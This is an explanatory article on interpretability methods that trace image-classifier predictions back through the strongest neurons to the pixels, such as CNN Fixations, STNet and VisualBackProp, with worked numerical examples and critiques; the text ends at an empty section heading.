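# Explaining image classifiers by tracing the strongest neurons back to the image

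## What the method does and the network terms it needs

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a label, such as "tabby cat" or "school bus". Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions of numerical settings, and they give no reason for the label. One family of methods is meant to explain the label afterwards by marking the places in the image that led to it. The procedure starts at the output neuron for the predicted class and works backwards through the network. It finds the neurons in the layer below that contributed most to that neuron, then the neurons that contributed most to those, and so on down to the pixels. The user sees the resulting positions as dots on the image or as a heat map.

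Suppose a network labels a photograph of a dog on a lawn as "dog". Dots on the dog's head suggest that the output depends on the head, while dots on the grass suggest that the network learned a shortcut and may fail on a dog indoors. If the label is wrong, the dots may show which part of the image caused the error. *CNN Fixations* (Mopuri, Garg and Babu, 2017) proposes this use for its version of the method.

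In the terms of the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025), an explanation that traces a prediction back to the image is local, because it covers one prediction rather than the network's general behaviour, and post-hoc, because it is produced after training and leaves the network unchanged. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) states the task as ranking an image's pixels by their influence on the network's score for a given class. Methods differ largely in how they define influence. A backward trace defines it as contribution, which has an exact definition once the parts of the network are clear.

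### How a convolutional network computes a score

Researchers developed these methods for convolutional networks. According to *Convolutional Neural Networks*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, these networks led to the breakthrough on the ImageNet image collection and remain central to computer vision alongside the newer vision transformers.

A neuron in such a network multiplies some numbers from the layer below by weights, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. The result for a given image is the neuron's activation. The weights and biases are fixed after training, so only the activations change from image to image.

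In a convolutional layer, the weights form a small grid, called a filter, that slides across the image. In an example from Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutions for Images*, the image has the rows (0, 1, 2), (3, 4, 5) and (6, 7, 8), and the filter has the rows (0, 1) and (2, 3). At the upper left, the filter covers the values 0, 1, 3 and 4, and the sum of products is 0×0 + 1×1 + 3×2 + 4×3 = 19. One step to the right the sum is 25, and the two lower positions give 37 and 43. These four sums form a channel, the grid of activations that one filter produces across the image. Each activation belongs to its own neuron, and the neurons in a channel share their weights and differ only in the patch they cover.

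A colour image has three channels, for red, green and blue. A filter spans all the channels of the layer below and sums over them (University of Pisa lecture notes). A two-by-two filter on a colour image therefore has twelve weights but produces a single channel, and a layer with 64 filters produces 64 channels.

A neuron's receptive field is the part of the layer below, or of the image, that can influence it. For the neuron with activation 19, that is the four pixels at the upper left. A second two-by-two filter, applied to the grid of four activations, fits in only one position and so yields one neuron. Its receptive field is all four neurons in the layer below and all nine pixels in the image. Receptive fields grow this way with every layer, so a neuron near the output may depend on the whole image.

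Two simpler operations come between these layers. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The same textbook chapter describes a filter (1, −1) that detects vertical edges. It gives 1 where white turns to black, −1 where black turns to white, and 0 elsewhere. ReLU leaves only the white-to-black edge, so the network would need another filter with the signs reversed to detect the black-to-white edge. Max pooling shrinks a grid by keeping only the largest activation in each small window. It reduces the grid of 19, 25, 37 and 43 to 43.

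Pooling also drops the information that 43 came from the lower right. According to Dive into Deep Learning's *Pooling*, networks gather their information into coarser and coarser grids because the final question usually concerns the whole image (does it contain a cat?). A classifier can do without the exact position, but an explanation needs it, so the trace has to recover it from the activations stored during the forward pass (the computation from image to output).

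The fully connected layers come last, and each of their neurons takes input from every activation in the layer below. The final layer has one neuron for each class, whose output is the class score. Stanford's course notes, *Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the simplest arrangement as input, convolution, ReLU, pooling, fully connected. Real networks repeat the early steps. Simonyan and colleagues' network had five convolutional layers, with 64 filters in the first and 256 in each of the others, and its final fully connected layer produced 1,000 class scores.

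### Activation and contribution

A small example is enough to show what a trace uses. The input has three pixels with values (2, 1, 3), and the network has three ReLU neurons, has no biases, and chooses between two classes, A and B.

| Neuron | Weights on the pixels | Activation | Weight to A | Contribution to A | Weight to B | Contribution to B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | (1, 1, 0) | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 | 6 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
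| Second | (0, 1, 1) | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 | 4 | −1 | −4 |
| Third | (2, −1, 0) | 4 − 1 = 3 | −1 | −3 | 1 | 3 |
| Class score | | | | 7 | | 3.5 |

The network predicts A. It is small but has the structure of a convolutional network. The first and second neurons apply one filter, (1, 1), at its two possible positions, so together they form a channel. The third neuron applies another filter, (2, −1), at the left position. At the right position, that filter would give 2×1 − 3 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0, so leaving out a neuron there makes no difference for this image.

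The contribution of a lower neuron to a higher one is the lower neuron's activation times the weight that connects them. The second neuron has the strongest activation, 4, but the first contributes most to class A, with 6 (3×2) against 4 for the second and −3 for the third. Tracing back from the most active neuron leads to the second and third pixels, while tracing back from the largest contributor leads to the first and second. The first and third neurons have the same activation, but the first raises the score for A and the third lowers it. Because contribution depends on the connection as well as the neuron and the image, the explanation depends on which class is chosen.

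The class the user asks about doesn't always affect the trace much. The first neuron is the largest contributor to class B, with 4.5, as well as to class A. A trace that keeps only the largest contributor will therefore pass through this neuron for either class, which is a problem if the user wants to know why the network chose A over B. The second neuron separates the two classes most sharply, adding 4 to A and subtracting 4 from B.

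ReLU leaves no negative activations, so the contribution from one of these neurons has the same sign as the weight. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) calls a connection excitatory if its weight is zero or more and inhibitory if it is negative. The signs of the contribution and the weight may differ at the network's input, where pixel values can be negative, as in the zero-centred images that Simonyan and colleagues used to train their network.

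The contributions add up to the score, which for A is 6 + 4 − 3 = 7. A bias, if there were one, would be added to this sum without belonging to any neuron. This last step of the network is a linear model, which Mumuni and Mumuni count among the most interpretable models because each input has a coefficient that shows the strength and direction of its effect. They caution that when the inputs are correlated, the coefficients no longer adequately show what each input contributes. Neurons with overlapping receptive fields are likely to be correlated. For example, the first and second neurons both take in the middle pixel, so a brighter middle pixel raises both.

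One layer further down, the pixels' contributions to a neuron add up to the input of its ReLU, which can differ from the neuron's activation. If the first pixel were 0 instead of 2, the contributions to the third neuron would add up to −1, but its activation would be 0. Making the middle pixel slightly brighter or darker would then not change that activation.

The class score also differs from the percentage that a classifier usually displays. To get probabilities, the network raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total over all classes, an operation known as softmax. For the scores 7 and 3.5, this gives class A a probability of about 97 percent. If the score for B fell to 0, the probability of A would rise to 99.9 percent, even though the evidence for A was the same. When Simonyan and colleagues generated artificial images to represent a class, they maximised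 the score, because the probability can also be raised by lowering the scores of other classes. Maximising the probability gave less distinct images. For the same reason, it makes sense to explain the score rather than the probability.

### Selective Tuning

The idea of a competition that runs down through the layers comes from research on attention in primates. John Tsotsos, a computer scientist at York University in Toronto, developed it in a model called Selective Tuning. In *Modeling visual attention via selective tuning*, Tsotsos, Culhane and colleagues (1995) presented the model as both a hypothesis about the primate brain and a method for robot vision. In *Attentional Modulation and Selection*, Rothenstein and Tsotsos (2014) credit two forerunners, Peter Milner for an early suggestion of tracing connections back from the top and Kunihiko Fukushima for a working version in the Neocognitron,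 which was also an ancestor of today's convolutional networks.

The model addresses the loss of position that pooling causes in a classifier. In *Attending to visual motion*, Tsotsos, Liu and colleagues (2005) argue that a hierarchy with overlapping receptive fields can find the strongest stimulus in a scene but cannot locate it with a forward pass alone, because the signal has spread across the output layer. Receptive fields of every possible size in every layer would solve this but cause a combinatorial explosion. They therefore conclude that location has to come from a pass that runs from the output layer back toward the input.

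*Attending to Motion* (Tsotsos, Pomplun and colleagues, 2002) describes the steps. Activity first spreads upward from the input. A winner-take-all process, which finds the largest value in a set, then picks the unit or group of units with the strongest response in the top layer. The inputs to this global winner then compete in the layer below, and the strongest response within its receptive field wins. The model prunes the connections that do not contribute to the winner and repeats this layer by layer down to the input. A last forward pass then processes the selected stimulus without interference from its surroundings. To move on to the next object, the model suppresses the surviving connections for one cycle so that the second-strongest response can win.

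Tracing was demonstrated on a hierarchy of motion detectors with input frames of 256 by 256 pixels and a top layer of only 4 by 4 cells. In one sequence, a box approached the camera while a checkerboard rotated. The model located the box first and then the checkerboard. The footage was chosen for the demonstration and no error rate was given, but the result shows how a trace can recover a position that the sixteen top cells could give only very roughly.

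More than one unit can win at each step. In the later description by Rothenstein and Tsotsos, every unit whose response lies within a margin θ of the largest wins. Taken literally, this rule makes units compete on their activations. In the three-pixel network, where the activations are 3, 4 and 3, a margin of 0.5 would select only the second neuron, and a margin of 2 would select all three. The first neuron, which matters most for class A, could never win alone. *STNet* (Biparva and Tsotsos, 2017) adapted the model to convolutional networks and made the inputs compete on activation times weight instead.

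Selective Tuning also differs from the methods that explain classifiers in that its pruning deliberately changes the responses of the units above, whereas an explanation method uses the forward pass without changing it. Selective Tuning rests on the assumption that a strong response means a good match between the stimulus and what the unit detects. Zhang and colleagues make the same assumption for convolutional networks and cite several studies in support. If the assumption is false for some neuron, a correct trace through that neuron can still give the user little information.

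### What a user has to settle

The definition of contribution gives a number for every connection, but the user still has to decide how many neurons to keep at each step, what to do with negative contributions such as the third neuron's −3, and how to trace through a layer that does more than multiply and add. Different choices produce different pictures for the same network and image.

Users also have to judge the map's faithfulness, the degree to which it shows what the network's output depends on. Mumuni and Mumuni warn that post-hoc explanations may not follow the true rationale of a prediction. A backward trace also leaves out a good deal. For example, if it keeps only the largest contributor to class A, it omits both the 4 and the −3. A map that looks sensible is weak evidence of faithfulness, because dots on the dog will satisfy anyone who already expected the network to use the dog,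 even if the score depends on the lawn.

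## Following a prediction back to the pixels, layer by layer

*CNN Fixations* makes these choices with a fixed rule for each kind of layer. The program stores every activation from the forward pass, then works down from the predicted class, carrying a list of winners from layer to layer. Except at pooling layers, it needs only the contributions to each winner, so there are no gradients to compute. Mopuri and colleagues call the positions it reaches fixations, by loose analogy with the points where human eyes come to rest. They published the final version in *IEEE Transactions on Image Processing* in 2019.

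### The rule for each kind of layer

In a fully connected layer, the trace keeps every neuron that contributes positively to a winner in the layer above. The size of the contribution doesn't matter, so 0.01 counts as much as 6. After ReLU, the trace keeps exactly the neurons that are active and have a positive weight to a winner.

Fully connected layers have no spatial positions, so the trace gets positions only when it reaches the end of the convolutional part. In VGG-16, one of the four networks in the experiments, that part outputs a grid of 7 by 7 positions with 512 channels, which the network flattens into a list of 25,088 activations for the first fully connected layer. The trace converts the index of each winner in this list back into a channel, a row and a column.

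At a convolutional layer, a winner's receptive field is a small block that spans all the channels below. With VGG-16's three-by-three filters and up to 512 channels, a single neuron can receive as many as 4,608 contributions. The trace adds up the contributions within each channel and keeps only the channel with the largest total. Each winner therefore leads to one winner in the layer below. If two winners lead to the same neuron, the trace lists it once, so the list can shrink on the way down but not grow.

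Adding up contributions within a channel can change the outcome. In the three-pixel network, the first and second neurons form one channel and the third belongs to another. Suppose the output neurons were convolutional, with receptive fields covering both channels. For class A, the channel totals would be 6 + 4 = 10 and −3, so the trace would take the channel of the first two neurons. For class B, the totals would be 4.5 − 4 = 0.5 and 3, so it would take the third neuron's channel, even though the first neuron makes the largest single contribution to B. Negative contributions can therefore keep a channel from being chosen at convolutional layers, whereas the trace discards them at fully connected layers.

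At a pooling layer, the trace goes to the largest activation in the window. This is exact for max pooling, because the layer passes on only that number. It is inexact for average pooling, where the other activations also contribute. If a window has the activations 3 and 4, the average is 3.5, of which 1.5 comes from the 3. Mopuri and colleagues give no separate rule for average pooling and justify theirs by saying that most networks use max pooling. But GoogLeNet and ResNet, which they also tested, average each channel over its whole grid just before the final layer. Taken literally, the rule would follow only one position per channel there.

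In the image, each winner has a row, a column and one of the three colour channels. The trace ignores the colour and marks the position with a dot. It merges duplicates, so a pixel reached from a hundred winners gets a single dot, just like a pixel reached from one. All dots count equally, and Mopuri and colleagues judge the importance of a region by how densely the dots cover it.

The backward trace has no numbers to tune, but the dots it produces depend on a design decision to keep all positive contributors in one kind of layer and a single channel in another. Mopuri and colleagues nonetheless write that the trace has no hyperparameters (settings that a user has to choose) and no heuristics. Further rules extend the method to networks with skip connections and to a program that writes captions.

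### What decides where a dot lands

The channel rule doesn't specify which position within the chosen channel the trace should go to. Mopuri and colleagues say the trace can either move to the channel's largest activation or keep the row and column of the winner in the layer above. They found no significant difference between the two options, though they give no figures, and kept the row and column in all their experiments.

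If the position stays the same across a convolution, the weights determine only the channel. All of VGG-16's convolutions preserve the size of the grid, so a dot can move only at the five max pooling layers, which together shrink the image from 224 by 224 pixels to a 7 by 7 grid. At each of these layers, the trace follows one of the four positions in a two-by-two window. Five such choices have 4×4×4×4×4 = 1,024 possible outcomes, one for each pixel in a 32 by 32 block. A winner's place in the 7 by 7 grid therefore determines the block, and the pooling layers determine the pixel within it. For example, a winner in the top left corner of the grid always leads to a pixel in the top left block of the image.

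The broad layout of the dots is thus fixed before the trace passes through any convolution. It depends on which of the 49 positions the trace followed when it left the fully connected layers.

A neuron in the 7 by 7 grid can respond to much more than its own block, since its receptive field is 212 pixels wide. If it responds to a dog's ear near the edge of that field, the dot still lands in the block at the centre. Under the other option, the position could shift by one cell at each convolution, for a total of up to 90 pixels in each direction, which covers the whole receptive field. The two options made little difference in practice, perhaps because the strongest activations tend to lie near the centre, or because the comparison was too coarse to show the shifts.

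The convolutional weights indirectly affect where the trace goes. Each pooling step picks the largest activation in one channel, and the weights above it determine which channel that is. In another channel, the largest activation in the same window may be in a different corner. This effect disappears below the lowest pooling layer. VGG-16 has two convolutional layers there, where the trace chooses only channels, the last of which is a colour that it then ignores. Skipping both steps would produce exactly the same dots. The filters of these two layers matter only because they produced the activations in the forward pass.

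Keeping the position can also take the trace through an inactive neuron. A channel's total covers a patch of nine positions and may come entirely from one corner, but the trace continues from the centre, where the activation may be zero.

### The small network, traced for class A

At the top layer of the three-pixel network, the fully connected rule keeps the first neuron, which contributes 6 to class A, and the second, which contributes 4. It drops the third, which contributes −3. The pixel values are 2, 1 and 3, and each remaining neuron has a weight of 1 on each of the two pixels it covers. The rule for the lower layer then determines which pixels the trace marks.

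| Rule at the lower layer | From the first neuron | From the second neuron | Pixels marked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep all positive contributors | 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Keep the largest contributor | 1 | 3 | 1 and 3 |
| Keep the position | 1 | 2 | 1 and 2 |

If the trace follows every positive contributor, it marks the whole image, so the user learns nothing about location. It reaches pixel 2 twice, but the duplicates are merged into one dot. If the trace follows only the largest contributor to each neuron, it goes from the first neuron to pixel 1 (2 against 1) and from the second to pixel 3 (3 against 1). Following the largest activation instead gives the same result here because the weights are equal.

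The last row applies the convolutional rule as Mopuri and colleagues used it. The image has only one channel, so the rule always selects it, and the neuron's position determines which pixel is marked. A filter two pixels wide has no centre pixel, so the table uses the left one as the position. For the second neuron, the rule therefore marks pixel 2, which contributes only 1 of the neuron's activation of 4. The rule would mark pixel 2 even if its value were 0 and it contributed nothing. Using the right end of the filter instead would mark pixels 2 and 3.

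### How You See Me

*How you see me* (Gandikota and Mishra, 2018) describes nearly the same procedure for VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16. It also shows a coarse version that stops at the 7 by 7 grid, divides the image into 49 boxes and highlights the box of the top neuron. An IEEE conference version, *How You See Me* (Gandikota, 2019), followed.

The main difference is how the program chooses the position. After choosing a channel, it moves to the largest contributor within that channel, so the weights help choose both the channel and the position. On the small network, this rule marks pixels 1 and 3.

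The description is somewhat unclear about how many neurons the method keeps. In the text, it keeps the top *n* contributors in fully connected layers and the strongest channel in convolutional layers. In the pseudocode, it keeps every neuron above zero in fully connected layers and every channel with a positive total in convolutional layers. With hundreds of channels per layer, the two versions could produce very different numbers of dots.

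The pseudocode also adds the winner's bias to each product of weight and activation before checking whether the result is positive, although the forward pass adds the bias to the sum only once. If class A had a bias of 4, the third neuron's −3 would become 1, and the test would keep a neuron that lowers the score. With any positive bias, even neurons with an activation of zero would pass.

Gandikota and Mishra tested the method on MSRA-B, a collection of photographs in which people marked the most conspicuous object. They drew a Gaussian (a soft round spot) around each traced pixel and applied a threshold to get a solid region. The region covered 80% of the object (a recall of 0.8), but half of the region was background (a precision of 0.5).

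They attribute the low precision to the network's attention to the background. The spots could also lower precision, since a wide spot around a pixel near the object's edge covers some of the background. They chose the spot width and the threshold after trying several values, and they don't mention using a separate set of images for this. They also don't give scores for any other method, so it's hard to tell whether 0.5 and 0.8 are good.

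Their reported intersection over union of 0.6 can't be right. Intersection over union is the area shared by the region and the object divided by the total area they cover. That total is at least as large as the region, so the intersection over union can't exceed the precision. For a single image, a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.8 would give 0.44.

They also observed that the dots fell on meaningful parts of objects whose class the network had never learned. The network may respond to objects in general, but it is equally possible that the trace follows strong activations whatever the label. If so, the dots would do little to explain why the network assigned that label.

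### Greedy tracing and the Viterbi algorithm

Gandikota and Mishra name the Viterbi algorithm as their main motivation. It finds the most probable sequence of hidden states behind a sequence of observations. *Hidden Markov Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains it with a diary that records how many ice creams someone ate each day. The reader tries to infer from these numbers whether each day was hot or cold.

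On the first day the diarist ate three ice creams. Multiplying the chance of each kind of weather by the chance of eating three in it gives a score of 0.32 for hot and 0.02 for cold. On the second day the diarist ate one. The best route to a cold second day starts with a hot first day and scores 0.32×0.4×0.5 = 0.064, where 0.4 is the chance that a cold day follows a hot one and 0.5 is the chance of eating one ice cream on a cold day. The best route to a hot second day also starts with a hot first day and scores about 0.038. The algorithm keeps both scores, each with a back-pointer to the state it came from, because the lower one may still belong to the best sequence. It picks the highest score only after the last day, then follows the pointers back.

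A backward trace resembles this last step, but it has no table of scores for complete routes. It's greedy, meaning it takes the best option at each step without checking whether another would lead to a better result overall. To see what it can miss, we have to score whole paths.

In *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*, Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024) express a ReLU network's output as a sum over paths. Each path runs from the input through one neuron in each layer to the output, and it contributes only if all its neurons are active. Its value is the input multiplied by all the weights along the path. Biases add similar terms that start at the neuron with the bias. The three-pixel network has no biases and six paths to each class.

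| Path | Value for A | Value for B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pixel 1, first neuron | 2×1×2 = 4 | 2×1×1.5 = 3 |
| Pixel 2, first neuron | 1×1×2 = 2 | 1×1×1.5 = 1.5 |
| Pixel 2, second neuron | 1×1×1 = 1 | 1×1×(−1) = −1 |
| Pixel 3, second neuron | 3×1×1 = 3 | 3×1×(−1) = −3 |
| Pixel 1, third neuron | 2×2×(−1) = −4 | 2×2×1 = 4 |
| Pixel 2, third neuron | 1×(−1)×(−1) = 1 | 1×(−1)×1 = −1 |
| Class score | 7 | 3.5 |

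For class A, a greedy trace that keeps one winner per step goes to the first neuron and then to pixel 1. This path has a value of 4, the highest in its column. For class B, the trace also goes to the first neuron, which contributes 4.5, and then to pixel 1 along a path with a value of 3. The best path for B runs through the third neuron and has a value of 4. The trace misses it because it picks the neuron with the largest contribution, which is the sum of all the paths through that neuron. The third neuron contributes only 3 to B, since its path from pixel 2 has a value of −1. Both paths to B start at pixel 1, so the mistake would not show in the picture. In a larger network, the best path could start at a different pixel from the one the trace finds.

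*Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2023) makes an exact search possible by modifying backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients. Backpropagation multiplies the weights along each path and adds up the products of the paths that meet at a neuron. If the program keeps the largest product instead of adding, and stores a pointer to where it came from, it finds the path with the highest product. The same change turns the algorithm that computes the total probability of the ice cream diary into the Viterbi algorithm. The number of steps grows in proportion to the number of connections, whereas the number of paths usually grows exponentially with depth. To rank paths by the values in the table, the program would also have to multiply each product by the value of the pixel at the end of the path.

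Negative weights complicate the search. Two of them in a row make a positive path, as with pixel 2, the third neuron and class A. *CNN Fixations* can't find this path because it drops the third neuron at the first step. Du and colleagues solve the problem by storing two values at every neuron, the most positive and the most negative, each with its own pointer. They applied the search to language models, not image classifiers. Their code took up to several minutes per sentence on a small model when it also computed two other quantities.

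Some definitions of influence rule out an exact search of this kind. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, study a language model and average the value of each path over many versions of the input. They conclude that this averaging prevents a step-by-step search for the best path, so they use a greedy search instead. To check it, they compared 100 traces in each of two tasks with 1,000 random alternatives per trace, and the greedy traces beat nearly all of them. This is good evidence that greedy search does much better than chance, but weak evidence that it finds the best path, because a random sample of 1,000 is unlikely to include that path. Their search also uses more information than *CNN Fixations*, because at every step it scores a candidate by the influence of all the paths to the output that run through it and the neurons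 chosen so far.

*CNN Fixations* discards, at each step, how much a selected neuron mattered to the class. Pixel 3 contributes 3 to the second neuron, and pixel 1 contributes 2 to the first, so pixel 3 looks stronger. But the first neuron's weight to class A is 2 and the second's is 1, so through these neurons pixel 1 adds 4 to the class score and pixel 3 adds only 3. Lim and colleagues avoid this error in their layer-by-layer selection by carrying the weights of the path so far down to the next layer.

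At every step, they also compare the classes by applying a softmax to each neuron's contributions to all of them. This gives each neuron a share for the chosen class, and they keep the neurons with the highest shares. In the small network, the first neuron contributes 6 to class A and 4.5 to the other class, so its share for class A is 0.82. The second contributes 4 and −4, so its share is more than 0.99. Keeping only one neuron would therefore select the second, which covers pixels 2 and 3, whereas tracing by contribution alone would select the first.

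The comparison with Viterbi has a more basic weakness. Looking for the most probable sequence makes sense for the diary, because each day was either hot or cold and only one sequence of weather took place. In a network, all the active paths operate at once, and the score is their sum. Pixel 1 adds 4 to the score for class A through the first neuron and subtracts 4 through the third, so its net contribution is zero, but the greedy trace and the exact search both mark it as the most important pixel.

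## Deciding how many neurons to keep at each layer

A trace that keeps only the strongest neuron at each step ends at a single pixel. If that pixel is on a dog's nose, the user can't tell whether the network relied on the nose or on the whole head. Keeping more neurons helps, but each one starts its own branch, so the number of possible paths multiplies at every layer. VGG-16 has sixteen layers with weights. A trace that keeps two neurons for each one it reaches could follow 2¹⁶ = 65,536 paths through them, while the image has only 50,176 pixels. Many of the paths would meet, but a rule that keeps few neurons at each step can still mark most of the image.

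Extra winners can also make the map less specific to the class. *TSGB* (2021) describes this for VGG-16's "tiger cat" neuron. The neurons that contribute positively to it seem to respond to broad features, such as animal heads in general, rather than specifically to a cat's head or tail. A trace that follows all of them could therefore mark a dog sitting next to the cat. The small network's first neuron has the same problem, since it contributes 6 to class A and 4.5 to class B.

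### Outweighing the negative contributions

STNet, the version of Selective Tuning for convolutional networks, sets the number of winners separately for each neuron on the way down. It adds up all the negative contributions to the neuron, then adds the positive ones, largest first, until the total rises above zero. The positive contributions added by then are the winners, and STNet drops the rest.

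For class A in the small network, the total starts at −3, from the third neuron. Adding the first neuron's 6 brings it to 3, so the program stops there and drops the second neuron, which contributes 4. The first neuron has no negative contributions from the pixels, so its total starts at zero, and pixel 1's contribution of 2 is enough to make it positive. The trace therefore ends at pixel 1 alone. It also ends there for class B, because a contribution of 4.5 just outweighs the second neuron's −4.

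Biparva and Tsotsos describe this as preserving the activity of the neuron above, by analogy with findings that neurons in the path of attention stay active. But the rule only keeps that activity above zero. With only the first neuron to offset the third neuron's −3, class A's score would fall from 7 to 3.

The number of winners thus depends on the total negative contribution to a neuron, which has little to do with how widely the positive contributions are spread. Suppose ten neurons contribute slightly different amounts, all close to 1. With no negative contributions, the rule keeps one of the ten and discards about nine tenths of the positive total. With negative contributions of −8.5 in total, it keeps nine. If the neuron receiving these contributions is active only because of its bias, the positive contributions never outweigh the negative ones, and the rule keeps every positive contributor.

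A second stage thins out the survivors. In fully connected layers it looks for outliers. The program computes the mean and standard deviation of the surviving contributions and tries a cutoff three standard deviations above the mean, then two, and so on down until at least one neuron passes. For contributions of 10, 3, 2, 2 and 1, the mean is 3.6 and the standard deviation about 3.3. The 10 first passes at one standard deviation above the mean, and it passes alone. Biparva and Tsotsos found that the method worked better with a looser cutoff, so they added an offset that lowers it by a set number of standard deviations. Their offset for VGG-16 is 2, which in this example would keep all five neurons. For AlexNet, an older and shallower network, it is 3, and for GoogLeNet 0. (A single survivor, as in the small network, equals the mean and can never exceed it, so the program has to make an exception.)

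In convolutional layers, the program groups the remaining neurons into connected regions and keeps the region with the highest score. The score is 0.2 times the sum of the region's contributions plus 0.8 times its number of neurons. For example, in a three-by-three patch, five neurons along two adjacent edges might contribute 1 each, while a neuron in the opposite corner contributes 20. The five score 0.2×5 + 0.8×5 = 5 and the corner scores 0.2×20 + 0.8×1 = 4.8, so the program keeps the five, even though the corner contributes four times as much as they do together. If all the contributions were twice as large, the corner would score 8.8 and the five would score 6, so the program would keep the corner instead. The balance between size and strength therefore depends on the scale of the activations, which differs between layers and networks.

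STNet's last stage divides each winner's contribution by the total for all the winners and multiplies the result by the signal of the neuron above. If several winners lead to the same neuron, its signal is the sum of what they pass down. STNet keeps the strengths that *CNN Fixations* discards. Zhang and colleagues' Excitation Backprop also passes down shares, but to every neuron with a positive weight. On average, less than 0.3% of STNet's downward structure carries any signal.

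Biparva and Tsotsos chose the settings by measuring, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, how well the resulting boxes matched those people had drawn around the objects. They used the same search to choose where the trace should stop. In VGG-16 it stops at the third pooling layer, before reaching the pixels. This tuning favours maps that resemble the object, whether or not the network uses the object.

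In one experiment, Biparva and Tsotsos switched off the second stage and kept only the strongest winner at each fully connected layer. The maps lost their sharp focus on the object, and they concluded that the network relies heavily on features from across the whole image. If they are right, selecting one region gives a neater map by removing evidence that the network used. In other photographs, the strongest region lay on a different object that often accompanies the class in the training images. They count this as a shortcoming because the box ends up in the wrong place, but a user who wants to know why the network chose the label would probably want to see that object.

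### Keeping the top channels

*A Forward-Backward Approach for Visualizing Information Flow in Deep Networks* (Balu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2017) lets the user decide how many neurons to keep. Its method, Forward-Backward Interpretability, keeps the *k* channels with the largest total activation. It also sends a signal back from the output and keeps a neuron only if this signal, multiplied by the neuron's activation, exceeds a threshold τ.

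The backward signal starts with the predicted class's score, while every other class gets the lowest score of any class. In the small network, A starts with 7 and B with 3.5. The program subtracts any biases and multiplies by the weights in reverse. The first neuron receives 7×2 + 3.5×1.5 = 19.25, the second 7×1 − 3.5×1 = 3.5, and the third −3.5, which ReLU sets to 0. More than a quarter of the first neuron's signal comes from class B, although the map is supposed to explain A.

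Multiplying by the activations gives 57.75 for the first neuron and 14 for the second. Both pass the threshold of 10 that Balu and colleagues used, and if the program repeats the test at the pixels, all three pixels pass too. A threshold of 15 removes the second neuron and leaves pixels 1 and 2, while a threshold of 20 leaves only pixel 1.

A suitable threshold also depends on the scale of the pixel values. If every pixel in the small network's input had half its value, both class scores would halve and A would still have the higher score. But the products would shrink to a quarter, because the forward and backward signals would each halve. With the threshold still at 10, no pixel would pass, and the map would be empty.

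Max pooling also requires deciding how many neurons to keep. *CNN Fixations* traces back to only the position that supplied the maximum. Balu and colleagues found that using a single position made the result too sparse, so they copy the signal to every position in the window and cap it at the forward activation. A two-by-two window can then pass the signal to four neurons, although only one of them determined the pooled value.

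Balu and colleagues tried different values of *k* on VGG-16. With about 10% of the channels, the maps lost many important features. With close to 100%, they were too noisy. Using all the channels and no threshold produced something close to deconvolution, which sends a signal back through the filters in reverse and drops negative values on the way. They settled on 50%, or 256 of the 512 channels in VGG-16's top convolutional layer.

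Balu and colleagues judged these results by eye on a handful of images. They also report less noise than in guided backpropagation, which maps how sensitive the score is to each pixel and drops negative signals at every ReLU. Discarding half the channels and then applying a threshold will almost inevitably produce a cleaner image, so the lower noise isn't evidence that the method kept the right half. They note that the user must choose *k* well, and that the channels behind one class may be similarly active for another.

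### Averaging all the channels

A program can avoid choosing how many neurons to keep by averaging all the channels in a layer. *VisualBackProp* (Bojarski, Firner and colleagues, 2016) does this after the ReLU step of each convolutional layer, which leaves one grid per layer. The program enlarges the deepest grid to the size of the one below and multiplies the two, position by position. It then enlarges the product and multiplies it by the next grid down, repeating this until it reaches the image. Finally, it scales the values to lie between 0 and 1.

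In the small network, the channels are (3, 4) and (3, 0), so their average is (3, 2). We enlarge this grid by adding each position's value to every pixel the filter covered at that position, as if all the weights were 1. The pixels receive 3, 3 + 2 = 5, and 2. Multiplying these totals by the pixel values gives 6, 5 and 6.

Multiplying the layers together keeps a location bright only if it is active in each one. Bojarski and colleagues rely on the idea that deeper layers contain less irrelevant information but are coarser than layers near the image. The multiplication is meant to combine the relevance of the deeper layers with the sharpness of the earlier ones.

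None of these steps uses the weights to the class scores, so the map of 6, 5 and 6 is the same for class A and class B. Evidence against a class brightens the map as much as evidence for that class. For example, the third neuron lowers the score for A, but it raises the value of pixel 1 from 3 to 6.

This is less of a problem when debugging networks that steer cars, the purpose for which NVIDIA developed the method. Such a network has one output, the steering angle, so the user has no class to choose. During training, the maps for an example image gradually picked out the lane markings. Between two consecutive frames from the road, the marking on the left disappeared and the map switched to the one on the right. In a sharp turn where the network made a large error, the map marked poor visual cues. But the method ignores the fully connected layers between the last convolutional layer and the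 output, so it can mark something that has no effect on the steering angle.

The method had to be fast enough to keep up with live video. A map took 2.0 milliseconds on a laptop graphics card, compared with 24.6 for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output score among the neurons of each layer in turn. Bojarski and colleagues found the two methods' maps very similar, again by eye. In a follow-up paper on NVIDIA's steering network PilotNet, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) ran the method on a test car's computer and showed the marked regions on a monitor. They also found that shifting those regions in the image changed the steering far more than shifting the background.

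The 2016 paper also gives a theoretical defence. It defines a pixel's contribution as a sum over paths, much as Lim and colleagues later did, with a correction for biases. VisualBackProp replaces the weights along each path with activations. Bojarski and colleagues argue that this makes little difference when the filters are small, because there are then few paths. But the number of paths also depends on the number of channels. By their formula, a neuron below a three-by-three layer with 128 channels, like one in their steering network, feeds 3×3×128 = 1,152 neurons. Small filters can also have negative weights, and the replacement discards their sign.

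### Keeping a share of the evidence

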